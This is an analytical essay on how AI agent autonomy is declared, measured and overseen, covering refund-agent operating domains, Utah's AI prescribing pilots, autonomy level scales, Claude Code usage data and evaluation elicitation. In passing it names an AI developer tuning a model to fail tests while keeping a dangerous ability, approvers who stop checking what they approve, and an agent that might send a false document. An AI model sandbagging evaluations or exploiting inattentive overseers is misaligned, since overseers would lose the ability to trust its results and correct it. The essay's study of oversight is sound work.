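(task = refund on one order of physical goods) AND (excluded matters = none) AND (channel = email OR web form) AND (language = English OR German) AND (words ≤ 500) AND (attachments = 0) AND (versions = declared) AND (order found = yes) AND (*h* < 24) AND (policy confirmed ≤ 30 days ago) AND (sender = account holder) AND (others working on order = none) AND (*d* + *a* ≤ 3,000) AND (*t* ≤ 10) AND (*c* ≤ 0.50) AND (payment attempts ≤ 1) AND [(parcel back = yes AND *a* ≤ 150) OR (parcel back = no AND *a* ≤ 40)]

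The page follows ASAM's restrictive mode, so anything it doesn't mention is outside the domain. A value that the software cannot determine also counts as outside. The required behaviour there is:

- If the agent has not yet tried to pay, it pays nothing, declines nothing and promises nothing. It passes the message to the employee on duty with the reason, and tells the customer that a person will reply within one working day.
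- If it has tried to pay, it makes no second attempt. It asks the payment provider whether the money went out, records the answer, and alerts the employee within 15 minutes.
- In either case it logs which part of the condition failed.

The software has to check the condition in stages. It can check the language and length of a message on arrival, but the price and the parcel's location only after finding the order, and it has to monitor time and cost throughout. It also relies on records, which can be wrong. If a warehouse worker scans the wrong parcel, the condition appears to hold and the shop refunds a jacket that the customer still has. The operational layer that Bensalem and colleagues propose has the same weakness, since it checks an estimate of the world's state.

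A shop owner who had this page could judge how strongly the demonstration supports the company's claim. If the presenter drew the 20 messages at random from requests inside the domain, 20 correct decisions are good evidence that the agent usually succeeds there. They don't establish a 95% success rate, because an agent with a true rate of 90% would get all 20 right about 12% of the time. To support the claim with 95% confidence, the company would need at least 59 requests in a row without an error.

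### Coverage and success

Suppose 1,000 refund requests reach a shop in a month, and 600 of them fall inside the domain. At 95% success the agent gets 570 right and 30 wrong, and passes the other 400 to staff. The share of all requests that it handles correctly without help is

coverage × success = 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.57

So 95% and 57% both accurately describe the same month. The employees still have to deal with the 400 handovers and correct whichever of the 30 mistakes they find. The 5% check covers 30 of the agent's 600 decisions and would on average catch one or two of the mistakes. Customers will complain about some of the others, but probably not about a refund that was too generous.

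The obvious objection is that a developer can choose a narrow domain to make the system look good. Declaring the domain before the test prevents the developer from selecting lucky results afterward, but a company that knows its agent well can still predict where it will perform best. Bensalem and colleagues concede an extreme case in their own architecture, where a layer that blocked every action would count as safe.

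The reply is to publish coverage alongside success. Here are three domains that the same company might declare, with invented but plausible figures:

| Domain | Coverage | Success inside | Handled correctly unaided | Errors per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One item, up to €20, parcel back | 10% | 99% | 9.9% | 1 |
| The page above | 60% | 95% | 57% | 30 |
| Every refund request | 100% | 70% | 70% | 300 |

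A buyer needs both figures. A company that advertised only the 99% would seem to have the best agent, although that agent would do about a sixth as much work as the second version. Multiplying the two figures can also mislead, because the third version then ranks first despite its 300 errors.

The reply holds only if the coverage figure comes from the buyer's own requests. A furniture shop whose typical order costs €400 would find almost none of its requests inside a €150 limit. Counting requests can also exaggerate the labour saved. If staff need three minutes for a request inside the domain and 12 for one outside, all 1,000 requests would take them 110 hours. The 570 that the agent gets right are 57% of the requests but account for only 28.5 hours, or 26% of the work. The company also has to count every request on which the agent acted. If the boundary check wrongly admits 20 exchanges,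 the company could leave them out of the success rate as "outside the domain", even though the agent acted on requests it was never meant to handle.

### A prescribing pilot in Utah

Utah uses written limits of this kind. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can agree to adjust how an existing rule applies to one AI product for a limited, supervised period, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. In October 2026, Nolla Health announced that it had authorisation for an AI that issues initial prescriptions for acne. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that the service starts at $4.99 a month.

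Much of the system's operating domain is public. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a service that offers topical treatments to adults in Utah and excludes oral medicines and severe acne. The AI uses facial images and structured clinical data, and the company states that it can select only from pre-approved treatment pathways. The pilot ends on 5 October 2027.

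The human support changes as the pilot proceeds. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before the patient receives it. In the second stage, the AI issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews the issued prescriptions daily. That stage lasts until about the 500th patient, although ASCO AI in Oncology describes it as "covering 500 patients", which may or may not include the first 100. After that, a physician reviews a weekly sample.

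The medical limits are the same in all three stages, so a domain that listed only patients and drugs would not distinguish between them, even though they support quite different claims. Nolla Health reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases, which leaves fewer than four disagreements in 100. In the first stage, a physician can correct those before the patient gets anything. In the second, the physician finds them up to a day late, and in the third, the physician may never see them. Quicker treatment may justify that risk for a mild skin cream, but safe results from the first stage would be partly due to the physician.

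The reported thresholds are numbers of patients. The World Economic Forum recommends that companies widen an agent's authority based on its demonstrated performance, but 100 patients provide only a little evidence. If none of the 100 received a seriously wrong prescription, the true rate of such errors could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. In an earlier Utah pilot, the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a summary by the law firm Dinsmore, reports that a physician must verify the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, after which reviewers sample about 10%. Counting by class is better because easy cases in one class can't loosen the review of another.

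Doctronic's terms also come close to requiring coverage. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) bars the company from using its exemption for any service outside its written proposal. Each month the company must report how many renewals the AI accepted and how many it denied, how many of each a physician reviewed, and how often the physician agreed. A system that turned away every difficult patient would have a high agreement rate on acceptances, but its denials would appear in the report, and physicians could disagree with them. The figures go to the state, which may have to disclose them under its public records law.

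Written limits have not ended the argument over whether the AI should prescribe at all. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the Doctronic pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and asked whether Nolla Health's system is a medical device that needs review by the US Food and Drug Administration.

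## The case for judging autonomy by what people still do

A shop owner can see from a written domain which requests the refund agent will take, but the owner also has to decide how many staff to keep. In the earlier example, employees would still spend 80 of the original 110 hours a month on the requests the agent hands over. Some researchers therefore judge autonomy by what people still do. In their view, designers choose the human's role separately from the agent's capability and operating environment.

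In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) treat autonomy as a design decision about how far an agent should work without its user. Even an agent whose only tool is a calculator is highly autonomous if it runs all day with nobody watching.

### Five roles for the user

To show that a designer can vary autonomy independently, Feng and colleagues change only the user's role and keep the model, tools, computer and request the same. In each case, the user asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

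| Level and role | How the work proceeds | What the user controls |
|---|---|---|
| 1, operator | The user plans and does the research; the agent suggests search terms, summarises reports and completes code | The whole plan; the agent acts only when the user calls on it or approves a suggestion |
| 2, collaborator | User and agent draft a plan together and divide the tasks | Can edit the agent's work or take it over at any time |
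| 3, consultant | The agent plans and does most of the work, and asks which literature to explore further | Can comment, pause the agent and request changes, but may be unable to take over |
| 4, approver | The agent works alone until it needs a password, gets stuck or reaches a consequential step | Can approve or reject, and choose in advance which actions need approval |
| 5, observer | The agent produces the finished report alone | Can read the activity log and press an emergency off switch |

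The agent asks a consultant and an approver different kinds of questions. At level 3, it might ask the user, as a consultant, what they want from the report, while at level 4 it picks a format and asks the user, as an approver, for a yes or no.

The user in this scheme is whoever makes the initial request, and may be another AI agent. An agent with an "approver" may therefore have no person approving anything. In the refund example, the user is the customer. On a strict reading, the five roles leave out both the employee who takes the handovers and the one who spent four hours preparing the shop's policy. Anyone who uses the roles to describe human labour has to add those people.

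### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body, such as a government institute or a non-profit evaluator, issue *autonomy certificates*. A certificate would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. The developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an *autonomy case*, modelled on a safety case, to show that the agent behaves at a given level and no higher. The outside body would then run its own private tests. If the developer changed the tools or the environment, the certificate would lapse until the developer renewed it.

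One purpose of judging autonomy by what people still do is to improve the safety frameworks of AI companies, which often treat an agent's ability to complete a dangerous task alone as a threshold. Suppose one agent can earn money without help and another can do so only after its user clicks "approve". The second agent would seem safer on a test of unaided success, although the risks are similar if any user can click "approve".

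Feng and colleagues suggest finding an agent's level through an *assisted evaluation*. The evaluator sets a success threshold and first runs the agent with no help. If the agent falls short, a standby user gives approvals and rejections in the next round, then advice, and so on until the agent reaches the threshold. The least help the agent needs to reach it determines the level.

Here is how that might work for the refund agent, with a threshold of 90%. The unaided success figures are from earlier, and the other two are invented.

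| Help allowed | Requests inside the written domain | Every refund request |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 70% |
| Approvals and rejections | Not needed | 84% |
| Advice when the agent asks | Not needed | 93% |
| **Resulting level** | **5, observer** | **3, consultant** |

The agent is the same in both columns, so the level depends on the requests the evaluator chose. An agent can also miss level 5 because its developer built it to wait for approval or because it makes too many mistakes alone, and you can't tell which from the level, even though the definition treats the two separately.

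### Levels adapted from driving

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, follow SAE International's levels of driving automation more closely. They use *principal* to mean the person or people for whom an agent acts.

| Level | What the agent does | What the principal does |
|---|---|---|
| A.0, none | Acts only as the principal dictates | Directs everything |
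| A.1, restricted | One automated task | Directly oversees all other tasks |
| A.2, partial | A range of tasks | Stays engaged, ready to take control at any time |
| A.3, intermediate | Most tasks | Gives input on critical decisions |
| A.4, high | All tasks in certain circumstances | Oversees when those circumstances don't hold |
| A.5, full | All tasks | Nothing |

The two scales can give the same agent very different ratings. An agent that only reconciles accounts overnight, with no one watching, is at level 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, it might be at A.1, since it automates a single task, or at A.5 if that task is all anyone expects of it. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of the field, accordingly separates scales based on the agent's task performance from those based on the user's role. A company that advertises a "level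 4 agent" should at least name the scale it is using.

SAE International requires operating conditions to be stated with every level from 1 to 4. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention circumstances only at autonomy level A.4, and put the environment under a separate score for *efficacy*, the agent's power to change its environment. That score runs from E.0 to E.5 and depends on how much the agent can alter and on whether it works in a simulation, through human intermediaries or directly on physical things. Two other scores cover the complexity of the agent's goals and the breadth of its tasks.

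The four scores form an *agentic profile*. Waymo's driverless car gets A.4 for autonomy and E.4 for efficacy. The language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools, gets A.3 and E.3, and the Go-playing program AlphaGo gets A.3 and E.1. The autonomy scores are debatable. AlphaGo chose every move itself, while people started the games and dealt with technical problems, so one could as easily give it A.4 for the fixed circumstances of a Go match. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel warn that changing a system's tools or deployment can alter its profile considerably. A score for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in one product therefore can't be carried over to another that uses the same model.

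### Scoring people, mission and environment together

Engineers of military robots had tried to combine the human role with the operating conditions long before. In 2003 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began a series of workshops for government laboratories, the armed forces and their contractors. Huang, Messina and Albus (2007), in *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework*, set out the results. They point out that a washing machine needs nobody during a wash, yet this alone doesn't make it highly autonomous. They score an unmanned system on three axes:

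- *human independence*, which includes the share of mission time that people spend intervening, the share of the plan that they wrote beforehand, and the operator's workload;
- *mission complexity*, which includes the number of subtasks, the need to work with others, and how much the system must plan as it goes;
- *environmental complexity*, which includes terrain, obstacles, weather and radio interference.

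To build a score, evaluators choose the metrics that apply and give each a weight. They break the mission into tasks and subtasks, score every lowest-level subtask on each metric, and average the weighted scores. They then average the subtask scores to score each larger task, and repeat this until they have a score for the whole mission.

In one example, a vehicle on a route reconnaissance has to move to a standoff position, at a distance from its target. It scores 6 on one mission-complexity metric, with a weight of 1, and 8 on another, with a weight of 1.2. The subtask's score is

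(6 × 1 + 8 × 1.2) / 2 = 7.8

The published formula divides by the number of metrics. Dividing by the total weight, 2.2, would give 7.1. Under the published formula, two perfect scores of 10 would average 11 with these weights, on a scale that stops at 10. Huang and colleagues leave open whether the weights should add up to a fixed total, and for now they allow only weights of zero and one in evaluations. Two teams that weight the metrics differently can't meaningfully compare their results.

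The scale for human independence bases some of its levels on how much of the time people interact with the system. Remote control scores 0. A system scores 1 if people interact with it 66% to 95% of the time, 4 if they do so 36% to 65% of the time, and 7 if they do so 6% to 35% of the time. At 10, human interaction approaches zero.

Preparation affects two scores. Planning by people before the mission lowers the score for human independence, while markers and positioning aids lower the score for environmental complexity. If technicians taped markers to a factory floor to guide a robot, the environmental score would fall, but the score for human independence could stay the same. Someone who saw only the score for human independence would not know about the markers.

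Workshop participants generally thought that a single overall number oversimplifies. A system that scores 5 on every axis has the same total as one that scores 2 for mission, 5 for environment and 8 for human independence, but the first does a moderately complex job with a fair amount of human help, while the second does a simple job with little. Participants disagreed about whether the axes are independent. Some argued that a mission's demands are the same whoever carries it out. Others replied that people and machines break a job into different steps, so its complexity changes with the human's role. Huang and colleagues did not resolve the question.

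### How much autonomy users give a coding agent

These schemes describe how an agent could or should work with people. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides evidence on what users actually do. It comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and Claude Code, an agent that writes software. The study covers whole interactive Claude Code sessions and 998,481 individual tool calls by customers' own agents. To protect privacy, the researchers had Claude classify the conversations instead of reading them themselves.

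A *turn* lasts from when Claude Code starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. The median turn took about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months. The largest change was among the very longest turns:

| Measure | Start of the comparison | End of the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9th percentile of turn length | Under 25 minutes (October 2025) | Over 45 minutes (January 2026) |
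| Human interventions per session, Anthropic staff | 5.4 (August 2025) | 3.3 (December 2025) |
| Sessions with full auto-approval | About 20% (users with under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (users with 750 sessions) |
| Turns that users interrupted | 5% (users with about 10 sessions) | About 9% (more experienced users) |

The 45-minute figure applies only to the longest one in a thousand turns, and it fell somewhat after mid-January. Anthropic suggests it may have fallen because the user base doubled and people returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined office work.

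Turn length is a poor proxy for autonomy. A model that generates text 2.5 times as fast could cut a 45-minute turn to as little as 18 minutes without people doing any more of the work. Splitting a job among several agents working in parallel also shortens turns, while harder assignments lengthen them. A turn can also run long because the agent is stuck, or because it guesses when it should stop and ask a question. Turn length also excludes the time a person spends checking the result afterwards.

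The number of interventions is better evidence, because it counts something people did. Among Anthropic's staff it fell by about 39% while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, so they were evidently not just leaving a bad agent alone. But the staff work for the company that makes the product, Claude judged which sessions succeeded, and interventions could also have fallen because sessions got shorter.

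Experienced users approve fewer actions than new users but interrupt more often. Anthropic explains that new users tend to approve each action before it happens, so they have little reason to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Part of the difference may come from the default settings, which require approval until the user changes them, and from which users stay long enough to reach 750 sessions.

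An experienced user of this kind fits none of the five roles well. Feng and colleagues' observer can only switch the agent off, whereas a Claude Code user can stop it, correct it and let it continue. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, adopt the five roles but let the observer intervene, so "observer" has two meanings. An OECD scale has a grade for this case. In the version that Lassiter and Bent reproduce, a "human-on-the-loop" system acts by itself unless a person stops it.

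The change in users' habits also suggests that designers don't decide an agent's autonomy alone. Anthropic designed Claude Code to seek approval by default, but many users turn that off. Anthropic concludes that the model, the user and the product together determine how much autonomy an agent has in practice. Since an autonomy certificate states a maximum, the issuing body would have to test the loosest setting that users can select.

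People also do work when they answer the agent's questions, and a developer who counted only interruptions would miss it. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Of its stops, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches and 12% were to request missing credentials or access.

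The evidence is less certain for customers' own agents. About 73% of their tool calls appeared to have a person involved in some way. Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds, because Claude sometimes saw a human where there was none. It also says that people may review an agent's work later, where the study could not observe them. If a shop holds all refunds for an employee to release each evening, the tool call looks like an autonomous payment even though the employee decides whether the money goes out. The 73% figure could therefore be too high as a measure of human involvement in the calls themselves, but too low as a measure of involvement in the finished work.

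### Overseers who cannot oversee

Naming a person as approver or observer doesn't guarantee that they can do the job. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) criticises descriptions of the user's changing role for leaving out the mental demands of each role. An approver has to know the subject, follow the agent's plan, remember what it has already done and foresee what the next step might break. But the agent produces text faster than anyone can read it, and after enough requests, people stop paying attention to what they approve.

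Mitchell and colleagues connect this to what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is when it fails. They cite research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would do what its plan described, and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Their position paper draws heavily on older kinds of automation and on users' own reports. It makes a good case that oversight can decay, but doesn't establish how quickly this happens with current agents.

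An approver who becomes less attentive can let many more errors through while keeping the same role. Suppose an employee must approve all 600 of the refund agent's monthly decisions, of which 30 are wrong. If the employee catches 90% of the errors, three reach customers. If fatigue cuts that rate to 30%, 21 do.

Anthropic answers part of this by arguing that effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, and that requiring approval of every action would slow people down without necessarily making anyone safer. It takes the higher interruption rate among experienced users as a sign of active monitoring. That is plausible, but interruptions show only that users were watching some of the time, not how many serious errors they missed. Anthropic also accepts that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Software is also unusually easy to check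 because a programmer can run it, whereas reviewing medical or legal work may take as much expertise as producing it.

Feng and colleagues themselves list meaningless approvals as an unsolved problem at level 4. Their certificate would cover the agent's behaviour but not whether its supervisor pays attention. A company could measure that attention by planting known errors among the decisions sent for approval and publishing the share that its approvers catch.

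### Reporting the human role and the environment separately

A role also holds only under certain conditions. The refund agent may need no help with a returned jacket but a lot with a damaged sofa. Feng and colleagues address this with their certificate, which names the environment as well as the level and lapses when the agent's specifications or the environment changes. This is a considerable concession to those who want developers to declare an operating domain. If a level is valid only with a description of the environment, someone has to write that description, and "a computer with a web browser" would be too vague to show when the certificate had lapsed.

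The main question is whether the human role and the environment can be reported separately. A designer can set them separately, for instance by requiring approval for every refund in any shop. But Safin and Balta argue that in regulated work the human role and the agent's powers constrain each other. When people have less opportunity to correct an agent, it must have less power to do damage. An agent that scans new legislation and posts summaries can run unsupervised because it can't change any official record, while one that files contracts needs a person's approval. They support this argument with two worked examples from the public sector but no measurements.

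Anthropic's data support the same conclusion. People appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex, so an average for all tasks would describe neither group. Anthropic suggests that this surprising drop occurs because approving each step becomes impractical when there are many. A developer can report the human role on a separate line, but because that role changes with the work, the line needs a separate value for each set of conditions.

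The two approaches still lead developers to emphasize different facts. A developer who starts from the declared domain can report that nobody helps during a run inside it, and treat the 400 handovers as outside the claim. A developer who starts from the work people still do has to report first the 80 hours that the shop's employees spend on those handovers.

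## The case for testing agents under the best conditions

A shop owner deciding how many staff to keep needs to know how the refund agent does on an ordinary day, but a government preparing for what agents may do in a year or two needs to know the most that one can do now, even if the attempt is expensive and someone has to help the agent past obstacles. Kapoor and colleagues argue for tests that serve the government's purpose, because abilities that agents now show only under favourable conditions may soon be widespread, and finding them early gives companies and public bodies time to prepare. On this view, preparation and help are legitimate parts of a test, since an evaluator who withholds them may report that an agent can't do something when it can.

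### How benchmarks err in both directions

Most evaluators measure agents with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that software usually marks automatically. Kapoor and colleagues argue that benchmark scores can be too high. A task precise enough for a computer to mark is also precise enough for a developer to train a model on, and test questions often leak into training data anyway. Benchmarks can also reward guessing. A model that always guesses will score higher on multiple-choice medical questions than one that admits doubt, even though a doctor would want to know when the model is unsure.

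Benchmark scores can also be too low. The iPhone app cost about $1,000 to build and publish, and nobody can spend that much on each of several hundred tasks or have a person standing by to solve every CAPTCHA. Benchmarks therefore run on small budgets, and an agent that hits an irrelevant obstacle, such as a CAPTCHA, fails the task.

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, has measured how much tests can understate a model's ability when the budget is small. One of its tests is a simulated attack on a computer network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed it without a budget of at least 30 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. On shorter hacking tasks, AISI estimates the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For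 the strongest models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that length from about 2 hours to about 14. If a score is still rising when the budget runs out, AISI treats it as a lower bound.

A higher token limit doesn't always help. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) found that raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. Raising it from 16,000 to 10 million added only 0.3 points on HealthBench, a medical benchmark. The FrontierMath test used only 12 problems, so the gain is between one and two more problems solved per model.

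### Open-world evaluations

Kapoor and colleagues want evaluators to supplement benchmarks with what they call *open-world evaluations*. They describe these along five dimensions:

| Dimension | Typical benchmark | Open-world evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | A sandbox, closed off from the outside world | Live users, services or platforms |
| Complexity and duration | Minutes or hours of human work | Days or weeks, in many connected steps |
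| Number of tasks | A large set | One or a few |
| Human intervention | People only set up the test | People may also clear incidental obstacles |
| Method of evaluation | One average score | Close reading of the logs |

No single dimension determines whether an evaluation counts as open-world. Anthropic's project to have agents write a C compiler counts, although it ran in a sandbox, because it was one long task that people judged by its details. Ordinary real-world use of an agent counts only if someone documents the agent's role systematically and in public.

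Whether an obstacle is incidental depends on the purpose of the test. If an evaluator wants to know whether an agent can prepare an app and take it through Apple's review, a crashed server is irrelevant, so someone restarts it and the run continues. But if the evaluator wants to know whether agents could flood an app store with spam, a CAPTCHA may be what would stop them. Solving it for the agent is fair only if a spammer would also have someone to solve it.

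Generous conditions also make a failure more informative. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers, $3,000 each for the model, and further credit for experiments. The evaluators stepped in three times, to repair a bug in the harness, to extend the five-day deadline by 24 hours when the agents rated their own drafts "Weak Reject", and to ask for a more readable rewrite. The papers' original authors then scored the agents' work 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

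The agents had so much help that a tight deadline or a small budget is unlikely to explain their results, and both left more than half of their model budget unspent. Repeating one task with another model and harness had a similar result. The study has limits, though. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and two research questions are a small sample. Kirgis and colleagues also planned to test newer models, which may do better.

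### Guidance on getting the most from a model

Evaluators call this effort to obtain a model's best performance *elicitation*. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI agents, lists it as a shared commitment in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which covers the policies of leading AI developers. In its example guidelines for elicitation, METR (2024) gives three reasons: someone may steal a model and train it further, the public will try far more prompts than any evaluator can, and a developer might have adjusted the model so that it fails the test but keeps the dangerous ability.

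METR's guidelines tell evaluators to handle a failure according to its cause:

- *Spurious* failures have an easy fix that would work on almost any task, such as a bug that cuts off the instructions. The evaluator fixes the problem and reruns the task, patches it and continues, or counts the run as a success.
- *Real* failures have no obvious fix, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical idea. The evaluator tries to reduce them on practice tasks, but lets those that appear in the final test stand.
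- *Trade-offs* have a fix that helps on one task and may hurt on others, such as extra code for a website that the browsing tool misreads. The evaluator may treat them as spurious, or fix the commonest ones in practice and let the rest stand.

METR describes these recommendations as informed guesses, and had not run a full evaluation this way when it published them. They suit a search for dangerous abilities, but a buyer could easily misread the results. METR's list of spurious failures includes stopping to wait for approval. If the refund agent paused before a €300 refund to ask an employee, an evaluator following the guidelines could count the run as a success, while the shop would count it as a handover. METR also warns against choosing which runs to exclude or repeat in order to lower a score, because it is worried about developers who want to seem harmless. A company selling an agent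 has the opposite motive, so its audience needs protection against choices that raise the score.

AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* summarises the institute's own practice. Its researchers set a baseline, run a pilot study, fix egregious failures and report both the techniques that worked and those that didn't. They also consider who might misuse a model, since a lone amateur has less skill and computing power than a well-funded group. This is a step towards declaring a domain, because a result obtained with a large budget then applies to people with similar budgets.

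Some help is so strong that few users could match it. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit many answers to each question, and in half of the runs told them whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, repeated tries added 25 percentage points with this feedback and 9 without it. Even the smaller figure overstates what a user would gain, because a run counted as solved if any of its answers was correct, and a user without the answer key wouldn't know which one to pick. McFadyen and colleagues consider the feedback most realistic where a checker already exists, as with code that must pass tests. A shop has no such checker for refunds unless an employee reviews each decision, which is the work the shop hoped to save.

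### Three claims from one success

An audience that sees an agent succeed may take it to support any of three claims:

- the agent *can* do the task, meaning that it has done it at least once;
- the agent *usually* does the task;
- the agent does the task *without help in ordinary conditions*.

An evaluator looking for early warning needs only the first. It is compatible with a low success rate, as a short calculation shows. Suppose an agent succeeds in 30% of attempts, and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that all five of five attempts fail is 0.7<sup>5</sup>, or about 17%, so the chance of at least one success is

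1 − 0.7<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.83

A developer who tries five times therefore has an 83% chance of a success to show, and a customer who then gives the agent one job has a 70% chance of a failure. Now suppose that a person cleared obstacles during those attempts, that half of all runs meet one, and that the agent can't get past it alone. Without the person, the success rate halves:

| Claim | Relevant figure | Value |
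|---|---|---|
| Can do it | At least one success in five attempts, with help | 83% |
| Usually does it | Success per attempt, with help | 30% |
| Does it without help in ordinary conditions | Success per attempt, nobody clearing obstacles | 15% |

Only the first claim is true of this agent. The second claim doesn't guarantee the third either, because another agent might succeed 95% of the time with a person standing by and almost never without one.

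One success is weak evidence about an agent's success rate. Even if the developer made only one attempt, the success rules out only rates below 5%, at 95% confidence. If the developer may have hidden failed attempts, it doesn't rule out even those. Kirgis and colleagues raise this problem with AI-written papers that pass peer review at a conference. A developer can easily submit many papers and announce only the one that is accepted.

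McFadyen and colleagues credit a model with a task only if it solves the task in at least two independent runs, which guards against lucky successes. With five runs, an agent with a 5% success rate has a 23% chance of succeeding at least once but only a 2% chance of succeeding at least twice. The agent with a 30% success rate would still pass 47% of the time, so the rule is better at excluding flukes than at establishing reliability. They report *reliability* separately, as the share of runs in which a model solves the tasks credited to it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* likewise gives separate figures for the task lengths at which an agent is expected to succeed 50% and 80% of the time.

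METR (2026) points out that going from 95% to 100% reliability can be worth far more than going from 40% to 45%. At 100%, the shop could stop checking refunds, but at 45% an employee would still have to check them all.

### What the six recommendations protect

Besides warning that undocumented help can inflate an agent's apparent autonomy, Kapoor and colleagues concede that a best-case success shows little about a typical attempt. Almost every published open-world evaluation they surveyed lacked a clear statement of what it measured, a record of interventions, public logs, or an account of cost alongside capability. They make six recommendations, each of which protects some of the three claims better than others:

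| Recommendation | Claim it mainly protects | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Specify what the test measures | All three | Readers know which claim a success would support |
| Document interventions | Without help | Readers can see when, why and how people stepped in |
| Analyse and release the logs | Can; without help | Outsiders can check that the agent did the job, and who helped |
| Monitor the run as it happens | Can | Someone may catch an invented answer before it passes for success |
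| Do dry runs first | Can | A faulty harness is less likely to hide an ability |
| Report the cost | Usually | Readers can see what a success costs, if the figure includes failures |

Two of these can weaken the third claim while protecting the first. A dry run is a form of preparation, since the evaluators repair whatever went wrong before the attempt they report. If a monitor stops the agent from sending a false document, that is an intervention. Evaluators should record both the dry run and any such intervention.

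The second claim has the least protection. Open-world evaluations are too expensive to run many times, and Kapoor and colleagues accept that one agent's results can vary more from run to run than results vary between agents. Reporting the cost helps only if the evaluator also reports the number of attempts. At $1,000 an attempt and a 30% success rate, each success costs about $3,300 on average, but an evaluator who reported only the successful run would put the cost at $1,000. Kapoor and colleagues therefore recommend publishing, where feasible, the success rate per dollar or the chance of at least one success in a stated number of attempts.

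### A declared domain or a full record

One genuine instance is enough to support a claim that an agent can do something. If an agent has published an app, it doesn't matter whether anyone wrote down the conditions beforehand, provided the record shows what the agent did and what people did. This is the best reply to those who want developers to declare the operating domain first because an evaluator who decides during a run which obstacles are incidental can excuse almost any failure. A strict domain could even defeat the purpose of the test, because an evaluator looking for surprises can't list them in advance.

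That reply works for the first claim but not for the other two. A success rate means little if the evaluator chooses afterwards which attempts to count, as the developer did who picked the best of 12 refund categories. And nobody can tell whether a run took place in "ordinary conditions" until those conditions are described. Kapoor and colleagues partly accept this, since they ask evaluators to specify what human intervention they allow, and how much.

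Kirgis and colleagues extended the deadline from five days to six after seeing the agents' own verdicts on their drafts. The papers failed anyway, so the extension made the negative result stronger. If the papers had passed, a full record would have supported the claim that an agent could do the work in six days with a person asking for a rewrite, but not the claim that agents usually do it in five.

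## The case that no list of conditions is enough

Any description of "ordinary conditions" assumes that people can name the conditions that matter. Ryan and McDermid, safety researchers at the University of York, doubt this for systems that learn from data. In *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, they argue that relying heavily on a human description of the operating domain will give developers false confidence and cause them to miss hazards.

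### Human categories and learned features

The argument starts with ordinary machinery, for which written limits work well. Engineers design a component for a range of temperatures, and a simple sensor shows when it has left that range. The operator also understands the surroundings much as the designer did, so they can often tell that something is wrong and step in.

Neither safeguard applies to a neural network. People define its operating domain in terms of road layouts, weather and pedestrians, but the network receives arrays of numbers and learns whatever patterns in them helped during training. It therefore has a second, unwritten domain, the set of situations in which it actually works.

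Ryan and McDermid illustrate the gap with a photograph of street art on a building, which the image-recognition program YOLOv5 labelled as a bus. A developer working from a list of road types, weather and traffic would have been unlikely to foresee that error. Their other example is the March 2018 collision in Tempe, Arizona, in which a test vehicle killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle. The driving system kept changing its classification of the pedestrian, lost the trajectory information as it did so, and failed to warn a distracted safety driver. Pedestrians and cyclists are both standard entries in an ODD, but a person pushing a bicycle doesn't clearly belong to either category.

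Ryan and McDermid think that more detailed domains, wider testing and more training data would close some of these gaps but would not remove the mismatch that causes them. The mismatch can also lead testers to focus on the wrong conditions, since fog and rain are hard for people but not necessarily for an image classifier. Their short position paper has no experiment, so it shows that such gaps exist but not how common they are. The refund agent could have such a gap too. Its written domain covers the language and length of a message, but its accuracy might depend on whether the customer gives the order number at the start or the end.

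### A million combinations

The conditions that people do list are also too numerous to test together, as the six driving attributes showed. Ten attributes with four values each give

4<sup>10</sup> = 1,048,576 combinations

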